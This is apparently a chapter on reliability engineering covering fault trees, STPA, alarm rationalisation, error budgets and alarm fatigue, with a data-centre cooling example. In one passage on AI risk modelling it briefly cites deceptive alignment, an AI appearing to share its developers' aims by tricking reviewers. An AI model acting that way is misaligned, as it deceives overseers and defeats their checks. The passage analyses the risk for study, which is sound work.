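A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. To find these sets, the analyst writes the tree as an equation and multiplies out the brackets. Let D stand for degraded cooling, A and B for the separate sensor failures, C for the shared cause, S for the alarm server and O for the operator. With a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or", the top event is

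D·(A·B + C + S + O) = D·A·B + D·C + D·S + D·O.

The tree has four minimal cut sets, one for each term on the right. Degraded cooling, a dead alarm server and a broken sensor A would together also cause the top event, but that set is not minimal because the first two cause it without the third.

The cut sets show the single points of failure before anyone assigns probabilities. In three of the four, one event (the shared cause, a server failure or an operator failure) is enough to leave degraded cooling unnoticed. The fourth requires the separate sensor failures to coincide.

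Large trees can have more than a million minimal cut sets, and software usually discards those below a very low probability threshold. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) show in *Actual causality in fault trees* that minimal cut sets can also help explain a failure that has already happened. An investigator can start by comparing the sets with the evidence.

Giving one event two names in a fault tree can hide a single point of failure. Suppose one power supply feeds both sensors and has a 1 per cent chance of being down. If the analyst enters this failure as both "sensor A loses power" and "sensor B loses power", the software treats these as independent events and multiplies their probabilities, which gives a 0.01 per cent chance that both sensors lose power. If the analyst uses the same name in both places, the software counts one event and gives the correct figure of 1 per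 cent.

### A worked example

Every input in this example is assumed. None comes from measurements in a data centre.

- Cooling degrades 0.5 times a year per row.
- The sensor pair fails to detect it with probability 0.0077, the figure calculated earlier for yearly tests and a tenth of failures shared.
- The alarm server is down with probability 0.004, the figure for one hidden fault in ten years and monthly tests.
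- The operator misses the alarm with probability 0.1.

Adding the probabilities of the three ways to miss a degradation gives 0.0077 + 0.004 + 0.1, or 0.1117. Multiplying by 0.5 gives about 0.056 unnoticed events a year per row, or 56 a year over 1,000 rows. Simple addition double-counts cases where two failures occur together. The exact calculation gives 0.055 per row, and the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

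Analysts use importance measures to rank the contributors. The Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the total that involves a given event. Risk reduction worth is how much the total would fall if the event never happened, and risk achievement worth is how much it would rise if the event were certain. The table gives the share and the two resulting totals for 1,000 rows, for which the current expected total is 56 events.

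| Basic event | Probability | Share of total | Yearly events if it never happened | Yearly events if it were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator misses the alarm | 0.1 | 89.5% | 6 | 500 |
| Shared cause disables both sensors | 0.005 | 4.5% | 53 | 500 |
| Alarm server is down | 0.004 | 3.6% | 54 | 500 |
| Sensor A fails separately | 0.045 | 2.4% | 55 | 77 |

The concentration in one event is typical. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events contributed more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability.

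Suppose the data centre can afford only one improvement. Adding a third sensor to each row, with any of the three able to raise the alarm, lowers the sensor figure from 0.0077 to 0.0052. That cuts the total by about 2 per cent, so 1,000 extra sensors would prevent roughly one unnoticed event a year. Halving the missed alarms cuts the total by about 45 per cent and prevents 25 events a year. The inputs are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. With these sensor figures, halving the missed alarms prevents more events than adding a third sensor as long as operators miss more than one alarm in 200.

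A small contributor may still need attention, as the last column of the table shows. The alarm server accounts for only 3.6 per cent of the total, but nobody receives an alarm while it is down. If one server handles all 1,000 rows, a cooling problem will occur in one of them about every 18 hours during an outage. The yearly average for a single row does not show that these problems without alarms would come in clusters.

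### Latent faults and shared causes

In a fault tree, analysts represent a fault that staff notice at once by its failure rate multiplied by its repair time. They represent a latent fault by an unavailability, the probability that the fault is already present when the component is needed. For standby equipment, Stamatelatos and colleagues use λT/2, the average unavailability derived earlier for regularly tested devices.

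Multiplying such averages at an AND gate gives too low a figure, as it did for the pair of sensors, so the analyst should calculate the gate's probability at each moment and then average the results. The error grows with the number of redundant parts. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, a 2025 tutorial, stresses that numerical results depend heavily on how the analyst models each basic event.

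Calculating the tree moment by moment also shows how protection varies over the year. Right after all the equipment is tested, only the operator can fail, and the row misses 10 per cent of degradations. Just before the next yearly sensor test, it misses 12.6 per cent. The change is small because operator failure accounts for most of the misses and does not depend on the test date.

A common-mode failure, such as C in the example, needs its own basic event because an AND gate would otherwise treat the copies' failures as independent. If a shared cause such as a power supply already appears separately in the tree, the analyst should leave it out of C's probability to avoid counting it twice.

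The cause of the cooling problem may also damage the equipment meant to detect it. Suppose one degradation in 20 comes from dirty coolant that also fouls both flow sensors. Those degradations all go unnoticed, so the number missed across 1,000 rows rises from 56 to about 78 a year. More flow sensors of the same kind would not help, but a temperature sensor outside the coolant might.

### What trees leave out

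A fault tree contains only the causes that its author thought of and judged realistic. Analysts also leave some causes out deliberately to keep the tree manageable. One ground rule they have used, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues, is to leave out wiring faults such as short circuits, because these are usually much rarer than failures of major components. The rule allows exceptions, but a short circuit blew the fuses at Callaway and disabled its annunciators.

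Another rule excludes errors of commission, in which a person does something unforeseen, because the possible actions are unlimited. This rule would exclude the wrong keys that probably silenced the annunciators at Salem. The manual does recommend modelling equipment left in the wrong state after maintenance, such as the trigger that MISO's analyst forgot to switch back on.

Leaving causes out of a fault tree makes the estimated probability of the top event too low. The NASA manual calls top-event probabilities of one in a billion or less "fictitious" and says they generally mean that the analyst has missed more likely causes. Checking the tree against recorded failures helps find missing causes, but only those that have already occurred somewhere.

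Software is harder to include because it does not wear out. A bug causes a failure whenever its triggering condition arises, so the failure rate depends on how people use the program. The alarm software that FirstEnergy used had run for more than three million hours at various companies without the bug appearing. From that record, a standard statistical rule gives, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below one failure per million hours, or less than a 1 per cent chance of failure a year. The figure is valid only if future use resembles past use, which it may not on the unusual days when control rooms most need alarms.

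A backup computer also works only if the system recognises the fault and switches over correctly. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend assigning a separate probability to faults that bring down the whole system even though spare parts remain. FirstEnergy had such a fault when its system transferred the stalled alarm program to the backup server. A tree that joined the two servers with a plain AND gate would have greatly overstated how much the backup reduced the risk of failure.

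The result can also depend heavily on the figures for human error, which analysts take from databases of error rates per action, or from expert opinion when no entry fits. In the worked example, nearly 90 per cent of the result depends on the assumption that operators miss one alarm in ten. At that rate the total over 1,000 rows is 56 a year, but it would be 11 if they missed one in 100 and about 155 if they missed three in ten. The miss rate may also rise when many alarms sound together, as they would if a hot day degraded several rows at once.

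Equipment data can be almost as uncertain. One entry in the NASA manual, for external leakage from a burst disc on the space shuttle, lists no recorded failures. Its uncertainty range runs from one-fifteenth of the middle estimate to 15 times that estimate, so the upper end is 225 times the lower.

### Order and time

An ordinary fault tree does not track the order in which components fail. For example, a standby pump that depends on an automatic switch is useless if the switch breaks before the main pump fails, but a switch that breaks after the standby has taken over does no harm. An AND gate counts both orders. If the switch and the main pump each fail at a constant rate of once in ten years and nobody inspects the switch, the chance that both fail within a year is about 0.01, but only half of that is in the harmful order.

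Dynamic fault trees add gates for failures that depend on order or on other failures. A priority AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a set order. A spare gate brings standby parts into use one by one and can give them a lower failure rate while they wait. A functional dependency gate makes one event, such as the loss of a network switch, disable everything that relies on it. It can also represent power and cooling systems that depend on each other, a relationship that would create an endless loop in an ordinary tree.

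Software solves a dynamic tree by turning it into a Markov model, which lists the system's possible states and the rates of moving between them. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Three independent sections with 1,000 states each would need a billion states if solved together, so analysts solve each section separately and combine the results.

None of these gates represents gradual loss well, because an event in a fault tree has either happened or not. To include a gradual process such as a filter clogging, the analyst has to choose a threshold, for example a pump speed above 90 per cent, and everything below it counts as healthy. The tree therefore cannot replace trend monitoring, such as a control chart.

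The usual calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, so it leaves out wear. That assumption may be poor for AI data centres. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that rapid swings in demand make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than expected. Failure rates from older data centres would then be too low. The swings could also be a shared cause of failure, because they strain power and cooling equipment at the same time.

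### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that many accidents in modern systems involve no component failure. Each part does what its designers specified, and the harm comes from the way the parts interact. A method that searches for failed parts will miss such accidents however carefully the analyst applies it.

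Her alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. Controllers include software, operators and managers. For every command, the analyst then asks whether harm could follow in four cases:

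- The controller does not give the command.
- It gives the command when it should not.
- It gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or continues too long.

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each harmful case might occur, such as missing feedback or a controller with an inaccurate model of the process.

In the cooling loop with the clogged filter, the controller keeps issuing the command "raise the pump speed" for twenty weeks, which keeps the flow steady but uses up the pump's reserve. The controller is working as designed, so a tree built from component failures has no basic event for this behavior. STPA leads the analyst to ask what happens if the command continues too long, and then what feedback the operators would need. In this case, they needed an alarm on pump speed, which the loop did not have.

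An analyst who already knows about this problem can add it to a fault tree, so the disagreement is mainly about how to find problems. Defenders of fault trees can reply that the trees still reveal single points of failure, as the example's minimal cut sets do without any numbers. STPA deliberately gives no probabilities, so a manager can't use it to find out that a third sensor would cut unnoticed events by 2 per cent, while better alarm response would cut them by 45 per cent. But a numerical ranking covers only the events in the tree, and may draw money away from problems that have no failure rate. It therefore seems sensible to use STPA to look for hazards and a fault tree to compare repairs where the probabilities are good enough.

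### Use in AI and data centres

AI risk researchers have begun to borrow these methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an approach in which analysts map failure pathways with fault trees and event trees, then assign a probability to each step. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches forward depending on whether each protection works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, discusses both kinds of tree alongside a separate tradition of threat models for misuse and loss of control.

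Drawing a fault tree is easier than obtaining the probabilities for it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates FMEA with an AI system's alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback. The failure is deceptive alignment, in which the system only appears to share its developers' aims, and the cause is training that rewards outputs that trick reviewers. The paper rates the severity as catastrophic and the likelihood as "low but non-zero". That likelihood rating may justify further study, but it can't be used to calculate the probability at an AND gate, which requires a number.

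The parts of data-centre cooling systems are better understood, and engineers have modelled these systems with methods related to the fault tree. *Reliability and Availability Analysis of Data Center Thermal Management System*, from CALCE, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a study of a 2.4-kilowatt liquid-cooled unit. The team used a reliability block diagram, which shows the combinations of working parts that keep a system running, to check the design against a target of at least 95 per cent availability, or no more than 438 hours of downtime a year. Meeting a target in a model is weaker evidence than matching a record of failures in service. *Physics of Failure Approach for Reliability Analysis of Liquid Cooled Data Centers*, by Gandikota, Mittakolu and colleagues, instead estimates the reliability of a rack's cooling loop from the mechanisms that damage its parts.

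The moderator of a panel announced in IEEE's *How to do reliability assessment of data centers* (2026) used fault trees to calculate the reliability of power systems while at the consultancy MTechnology, where he worked from 2000 to 2023.

An operator with many similar rows could check a tree against its own records fairly quickly. Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest comparing a tree's intermediate events with failure data, because they happen more often than the top event. The worked example predicts 125 degradations over 1,000 rows in three months, of which about 14 would go unnoticed. Random variation would usually keep the unnoticed count between about 7 and 21. If the flow records showed 30 degradations that nobody had answered in time, at least one of the inputs would be wrong, and test alarms would show whether the operators' miss rate was wrong.

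## Deciding what should raise an alarm

When a cooling problem went unnoticed in the fault tree, it was usually because an operator missed an alarm. Operators miss more alarms when many alarms need no action, so the chemical, oil and power industries have written rules on which conditions should raise one. These rules exclude most slow losses, so a plant that follows them needs another way to get somebody to change a clogging filter.

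### The rule in the standards

The main American standard on alarms is the International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2. IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, and many plants also use EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), or EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment owners. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that tells the operator about "an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition requiring a timely response", as quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*.

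exida's *Alarm Management*, from a safety consultancy, goes through the definition phrase by phrase. A signal that informs an engineer, a maintenance technician or a manager is not an alarm, because an alarm is for the operator. "Pump stopped" is not an alarm either if the pump normally stops at that point. Software may also compare a reading with a limit just to record data or start an automatic action. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need enough time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse.

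Anything that fails these tests belongs in a log or a report. EEMUA 191 has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, so a plant can show operators useful information without sounding an alarm.

### Rationalising one alarm

In a review called rationalisation, a team compares each proposed alarm with the rule and records why the plant needs it. According to ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024), the review determines the alarm's limit, consequence, operator action, priority and class. The table shows this review for two proposed cooling-loop alarms, using invented figures.

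| | Low coolant flow | High pump speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failing pump | Clogging filter |
| Consequence | Machines overheat and shut down | Loop loses its reserve |
| Response | Start the standby pump | Change the filter |
| Time available | 30 minutes | Several months |
| Priority | High | None, because it is not an alarm |
| Limit | 85 litres a minute | Set by a control chart |

The alarm limit for low flow depends on how long the response takes. Suppose the flow from a failing pump drops by half a litre per minute every minute, and the machines overheat when it reaches 70 litres per minute. If the operator needs 25 minutes to notice the alarm, walk to the row and start the standby pump, a limit of 85 leaves five minutes to spare, because the flow takes 30 minutes to fall from 85 to 70. A limit of 80 would allow only 20 of the 25 minutes needed. A limit of 95 would allow 50 minutes,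 but if the readings have a standard deviation of 2 litres per minute, a healthy loop checked once a minute would raise about nine false alarms a day.

If the pump stops suddenly, no limit gives the operator enough time, and the machines need an automatic shutdown.

An alarm's priority reflects how serious the consequence is and how soon it will occur, and its class determines how much testing, training and documentation it gets. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* gives examples in which alarms that a company relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident are "highly managed" and have extra requirements, while alarms about equipment reliability are general. A data centre's cooling alarm would probably count as general, so regular testing would be the owner's choice rather than a requirement.

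HSE's *Control systems* gives one in ten as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly, and one in 100 as the best achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The fault tree used the one-in-ten figure, which HSE presents as a customary assumption.

### Settings that can hide a slow fault

After rationalisation, engineers adjust how each alarm behaves so that it does not sound needlessly. Every common adjustment can also hide a slow fault.

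With a deadband, an alarm that sounds when the flow drops below 85 might clear only when the flow rises above 90. This gap keeps the alarm from sounding repeatedly when the flow wavers around 85. But if a repair brings the flow back only to 87, the alarm stays active, and the flow could then sink to 75 without setting off a new one. OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* describes an alarm that stays active during normal operation as in effect disabled, because it cannot sound again if conditions change.

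An on-delay makes the alarm wait until the condition has lasted for a set time, which filters out brief disturbances. It also filters out a recurring fault if each occurrence is shorter than the delay. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running reliable services, gives the example of a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alarm with a ten-minute delay never sounds, even though the service is down half the time. Similarly, a pump could stall briefly but more and more often for weeks without setting off the alarm.

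An off-delay keeps an alarm active for a while after the condition ends, so that repeated disturbances produce one alarm. This can make a worsening fault look as if it is improving. With a 30-minute off-delay, a one-minute fault that recurs every 40 minutes raises 36 alarms a day. If the fault starts recurring every 20 minutes, the first alarm never clears and staff receive no new alarms.

Operators can also shelve an alarm, which takes it off the active list for a limited time. They are most likely to shelve one that keeps sounding, and a slowly failing part causes repeated alarms when its reading hovers near the alarm threshold. As with bypasses, the time limit is useless if every shift renews it, but counting how often staff shelve the same alarm would reveal this.

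Engineers may suppress alarms automatically when the plant is in a certain state. For example, a low-flow alarm serves no purpose while a row of machines is switched off, so the software disables it. If the signal that reports the row's state sticks at "off", the alarm remains disabled after the machines restart. Suppression can also hide a leak that develops while the row is idle, so staff discover it only when they need the row.

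A group alarm, such as "cooling fault, row 12", covers several conditions. If technicians leave a minor fault unrepaired, the alarm stays active, and staff may not notice a second, more serious fault in the same row. The alarm should therefore sound again for each new fault in the group.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle them. A much-cited example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how an electrical storm disturbed several units that morning. Lightning started a fire that shut down the crude distillation unit. The catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, was the only Pembroke Cracking Company unit that kept running.

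The control valve at one vessel's outlet was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing in until the vessel was full, then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which normally carries unwanted gas away to be burned. The flare system could not handle the liquid, and an outlet pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached an ignition source about 110 metres away and exploded. According to HSE, the explosion happened about five hours after the initial disturbances. The fires burned until the evening of July 26.

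According to HSE, the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* adds that most of the 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, including many that were only informative, and that nothing distinguished the safety-critical ones from the rest. It concludes that operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

Suppressing alarms from the units that had already stopped would probably have reduced the number of alarms, but that might not have been enough. The valve's indicator would still have been wrong, so the operators would still have needed to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. HSE found that the control screens did not give an overview of the process, which would have made this easier. It also blamed poor maintenance, a modification made without assessing its consequences, and attempts to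 keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

HSE recommended making safety-critical alarms distinguishable and limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor. It also recommended that the plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator responding to a control-system alarm.

### How many alarms a person can handle

The usual target of one alarm per operator every ten minutes comes from an HSE-commissioned survey of chemical and power plants, and *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reports the results. The survey concluded that this rate was very likely to be acceptable, according to *White paper makes sense of alarm system performance KPIs*, an announcement of a paper by M.A.C. Solutions and Lieven Dubois. The target was about 150 alarms a day in the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2 and about 144 in IEC 62682 (2014). The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 left it out.

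The target alarm rate is one that operators can handle comfortably, below the maximum they can manage. *Taming the wild alarm system*, from the software supplier Octave, gives 300 alarms a day as the maximum manageable rate and reports that unimproved systems commonly produce 10,000 to 20,000. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) lists a target of fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset. Another IChemE document gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

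There is fairly little evidence for these numbers. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) cites an HSE survey in which plants averaged about five alarms every ten minutes, and says that EEMUA's targets still had to be confirmed as attainable. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* warns that operators may be able to handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple. The numbers therefore seem to come from surveys and professional judgement, and there seems to be no sharp point at which operators begin to fail. The daily maximum is consistent with one accident, at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there received 300 to 400 alarms a day and routinely ignored them, according to HPOG's *Alarm handling*.

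An average can also hide an alarm flood. An operator who receives 144 alarms in one hour and none for the rest of the day meets the daily target exactly, so a plant should track its busiest ten minutes as well as its daily total.

If one operator watches 1,000 server rows, the target allows about one alarm per row per week. Slow trends won't fit within that allowance if each one sounds an alarm every day until somebody fixes it. But Stanton, Harrison and colleagues argue in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that reducing alarms has worked less well than engineers expected because it deprives operators of information. So a plant that removes an alarm should keep the underlying reading where staff can find it.

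### Error budgets

Software engineers have a method for turning slow loss into a request for action. They begin with a target, such as 99.9 per cent of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, the number of failures that the target permits. The burn rate is the speed at which the service uses up this budget:

burn rate = error rate / (1 − target).

A burn rate of 1 uses the whole budget in exactly 30 days. Over a shorter window, the share of the budget used is the burn rate times the window's length in hours, divided by 720 (the number of hours in 30 days). For example, a burn rate of 14.4 for one hour uses 14.4 × 1/720, or 2 per cent. Google recommends the following starting values.

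| Burn rate | Error rate | Window | Budget used | Time to use it all | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1.44% | 1 hour | 2% | 50 hours | Page |
| 6 | 0.6% | 6 hours | 5% | 5 days | Page |
| 1 | 0.1% | 3 days | 10% | 30 days | Ticket |

A page interrupts the engineer on duty, even at night. A ticket is a work item that somebody deals with the next working day.

Because the rules average errors over a window, a severe fault triggers them sooner. The delay is the window length multiplied by the rule's burn-rate threshold and divided by the actual burn rate. If a previously error-free service fails completely, its burn rate is 1,000 and the first rule pages someone after 52 seconds. An error rate of 1 per cent triggers a page after 3.6 hours, and 0.2 per cent produces a ticket after a day and a half.

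An alternative is to raise an alarm whenever the error rate exceeds 0.1 per cent over ten minutes. This catches everything, but Google points out that the alarm could sound 144 times a day while the service still met its monthly target. Those alarms alone would reach the process-industry benchmark's daily limit for one operator.

Google also adds a second, shorter window to each rule, usually a twelfth as long. The error rate must exceed the limit in both windows, so the alert stops soon after engineers fix the fault. Without the shorter window, the one-hour rule could keep paging engineers for most of an hour after the errors ended.

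The slow rule opens a ticket because nobody needs to act that night. When it triggers at a burn rate of 1, the service has used a tenth of its budget and will take another 27 days to use the rest. Waking an engineer would gain only a few hours and make them more likely to ignore the next page. A log entry would not be enough, because Google regards pages and tickets as the only valid ways to get a person to act. The process-industry definition leaves a gap between an alarm and a record, which the ticket fills.

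Error budgets can also miss or understate faults. If a service's error rate rises from 0.02 to 0.09 per cent, it has more than quadrupled, but the burn rate is still below 1, so no rule triggers. A cumulative-sum chart would detect the change. Measuring several services together can dilute a fault in one of them. If one of 200 equally busy services fails completely, the group's error rate is 0.5 per cent and its burn rate is 5, which produces a ticket but no page.

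With a target of 90 per cent, the one-hour rule can never trigger, because even a total outage has a burn rate of only 10. When a service has little traffic, the rule can trigger too easily. At ten requests an hour and a target of 99.9 per cent, one failed request uses about 14 per cent of the monthly budget. Google suggests adding artificial requests, but warns that their successes will hide a fault that affects only real users.

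The same arithmetic can be adapted to physical reserves. When clean, the cooling loop has 40 percentage points of spare pump speed. If technicians change the filter every 26 weeks, the loop can lose about 1.5 points a week without running out early. It is losing 2 points a week, a burn rate of 1.3, so the reserve will run out six weeks before the next filter change.

### Who owns a slow trend

A shift operator is a poor choice to be responsible for the clogging filter. Deferring the work by one day reduces the reserve by 0.3 points, so on any particular shift the operator can reasonably deal with something more urgent first. A named engineer should follow the trend from week to week and have the authority to order the repair.

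That engineer must be responsible for the trend, not just the task it creates. At Davis-Besse, staff cleaned the air coolers each time they needed it, but having to clean them so often was a sign of the leak.

A ticket also needs a deadline calculated from the trend. The loop's pump reaches full speed on day 140, so if ordering and fitting a filter takes two weeks, the engineer must start by day 126. The ticket should give that date, and the engineer should recalculate it every week in case the filter clogs faster. If the ticket is still open when the pump reaches 90 per cent of full speed, on day 105, a second notice should go to the engineer's manager, who then has three weeks to get the work started.

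## Alarm fatigue

Even when a plant's alarms are carefully chosen, most of the alarms raised can be false because real faults are rare. Engineers often react to the resulting alarm fatigue by filtering the alarms, which can hide a real fault along with the false alarms.

### Base rates

Suppose a detector has a recall of 99 per cent and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of healthy cases. The fault it looks for is present in one case in 10,000, which is called the base rate. The table shows the expected results for a million cases.

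| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Healthy | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in a hundred. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). For a recall r, a false-alarm rate f and a base rate b,

PPV = rb/[rb + f(1 − b)].

Better recall hardly helps, because even perfect recall would add only one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01 per cent. But if the same detector examined only machines already under suspicion, and one in ten of them was faulty, 92 per cent of its alarms would be real. Good maintenance lowers the share of alarms that are real. If a plant halves its faults and keeps the same detector, only about one alarm in 200 is real.

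Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector then misses more faults. Ugarov (2026) writes in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that the only guidance on where to set the threshold is an assumption that both kinds of error cost the same, which they rarely do. If checking an alarm costs $100 and missing a fault costs $100,000, a check is worthwhile whenever the PPV is above 0.1 per cent, so all 10,098 alarms in the table are worth checking. But an operator has a 37 per cent chance of finding no fault in 100 consecutive checks, and may well give up. People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one face a similar problem if nearly every request is harmless.

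### Distrust, overload and habituation

"Alarm fatigue" covers at least three processes. The first is distrust, which people learn from false alarms. The second is overload, when people get more alarms than they can handle, even if every alarm is real. The third is habituation, when people stop noticing a repeated sound. A more accurate detector should reduce distrust, but it does little for staff who get too many real alarms. A new alarm sound may counter habituation for a while without affecting distrust or overload.

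Most hospital research does not separate these processes. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many did not fully define alarm fatigue. The review's working definition combines sensory overload, emotional strain and desensitisation. Of the 27 measurements it lists, 16 were questionnaires, and only two of the studies were laboratory experiments. A nurse's high score on a fatigue questionnaire therefore doesn't show whether the hospital needs better detectors, fewer alarms or different sounds.

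### Responses to unreliable alarms

Psychologists have studied distrust of alarms in the laboratory, where they can control how many alarms are real. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About 90 per cent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, which is called probability matching. The other 10 per cent responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task had modest effects. Bliss published the experiment in 1995 with Gilson and Deaton as *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*.

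Probability matching, or responding to the same proportion of alarms as are real, is a poor strategy if people can't tell real alarms from false ones. When 75 per cent of alarms are real, someone who responds to all of them is right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75 per cent is right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent of the time. When 25 per cent are real, someone who responds to a random 25 per cent ignores three-quarters of the real ones.

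*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students did mental arithmetic while checking the quality of containers in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system flagged 80 per cent of the bad containers and 40 per cent of the good ones. The researchers kept these rates the same for everyone but varied the share of bad containers to give a PPV of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They told participants how accurate the system was and let them practise with it.

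By the second block of 100 containers, students in the group with a PPV of 0.1 were responding to about 16 per cent of alarms, and those in the 0.7 and 0.9 groups to almost all. Of the 35 students in the three groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of alarms, 16 responded to some and three responded to nearly all. Overload does not explain the difference between the groups, because the given rates imply that the 0.9 group received about 73 alarms per 100 containers and the 0.1 group only about 42.

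Ignoring alarms was also a sensible way to earn money in this experiment. Participants gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for either missing a bad container or reworking a good one. Participants whose alarms had a low PPV did more of the arithmetic, which also earned points. The percentages may not carry over to real plants, where missing a fault is usually far worse than making an unnecessary check. Still, the experiment shows that people adjust quickly to the share of alarms that are real, even if the detector has not changed.

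In the second experiment, participants could look up the data behind an alarm before deciding, though this took time away from their other task. Being able to check greatly reduced the tendency to ignore alarms. The benefit depended on how much other work participants had, but not on how much effort a check took. An alarm display should therefore make the underlying readings easy to access, and staff need enough time to look at them.

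### Relying on silence

People also have to decide how far to trust an alarm system when it is silent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes the engineer Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on the PPV, and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct. False alarms would then weaken compliance, and missed faults would weaken reliance.

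Researchers tested this with simulated drones. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens ran two experiments to separate the effects of false alarms and misses. Participants flew missions, searched for targets and watched the aircraft's instruments. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, compared a group with no alarm system, a group with a perfect one, and two groups with systems that were 60 per cent reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where participants looked and described results consistent with Meyer's distinction.

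Later work found that compliance and reliance are not fully independent. According to Manzey and colleagues, false alarms weakened both in experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, whose 2006 technical report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* asks whether false alarms are worse than misses. Manzey and colleagues also cite *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, as a challenge to independence. False alarms may therefore do more damage than Meyer's distinction suggests, because they also make people less confident that silence means nothing is wrong.

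When faults are rare, however, experience gives people little reason to doubt a silent alarm. In the container experiment, participants began to override a green light only when the NPV was below 0.8. The detector in the table is correct in all but one of its 989,902 silences. If it broke and never sounded again, its silence would still be correct in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so operators would almost never see it miss a fault. A better clue would be that the usual 100 or so false alarms per 10,000 cases had stopped.

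### Hospital monitors

Hospitals have studied alarm fatigue more than any other workplace, but most of their evidence concerns staff and alarm counts. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) noted in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* that there was little evidence that alarm fatigue existed in hospitals. They filmed patients in a children's hospital and timed how long nurses took to respond to alarms when no clinician was in the room. Nurses responded more slowly when the patient's monitors had given more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. This is a correlation, and a busy ward could cause both the extra alarms and the delays.

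A larger video study by the same group covered 551 hours of care for 100 children by 38 nurses. *Study*, a news summary in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 50 of 11,745 alarms (one in 235) needed action and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) also gives a response time of over ten minutes.

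HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, so they did not ignore alarms indiscriminately. Response times also rose by 15 per cent with every hour of a shift, which suggests tiredness as well as distrust. If that increase compounds, a response takes about three times as long after eight hours. The researchers suggested that long-term exposure to unnecessary alarms may matter more than exposure in the past few hours, in which case one quiet shift would not restore a nurse's response times.

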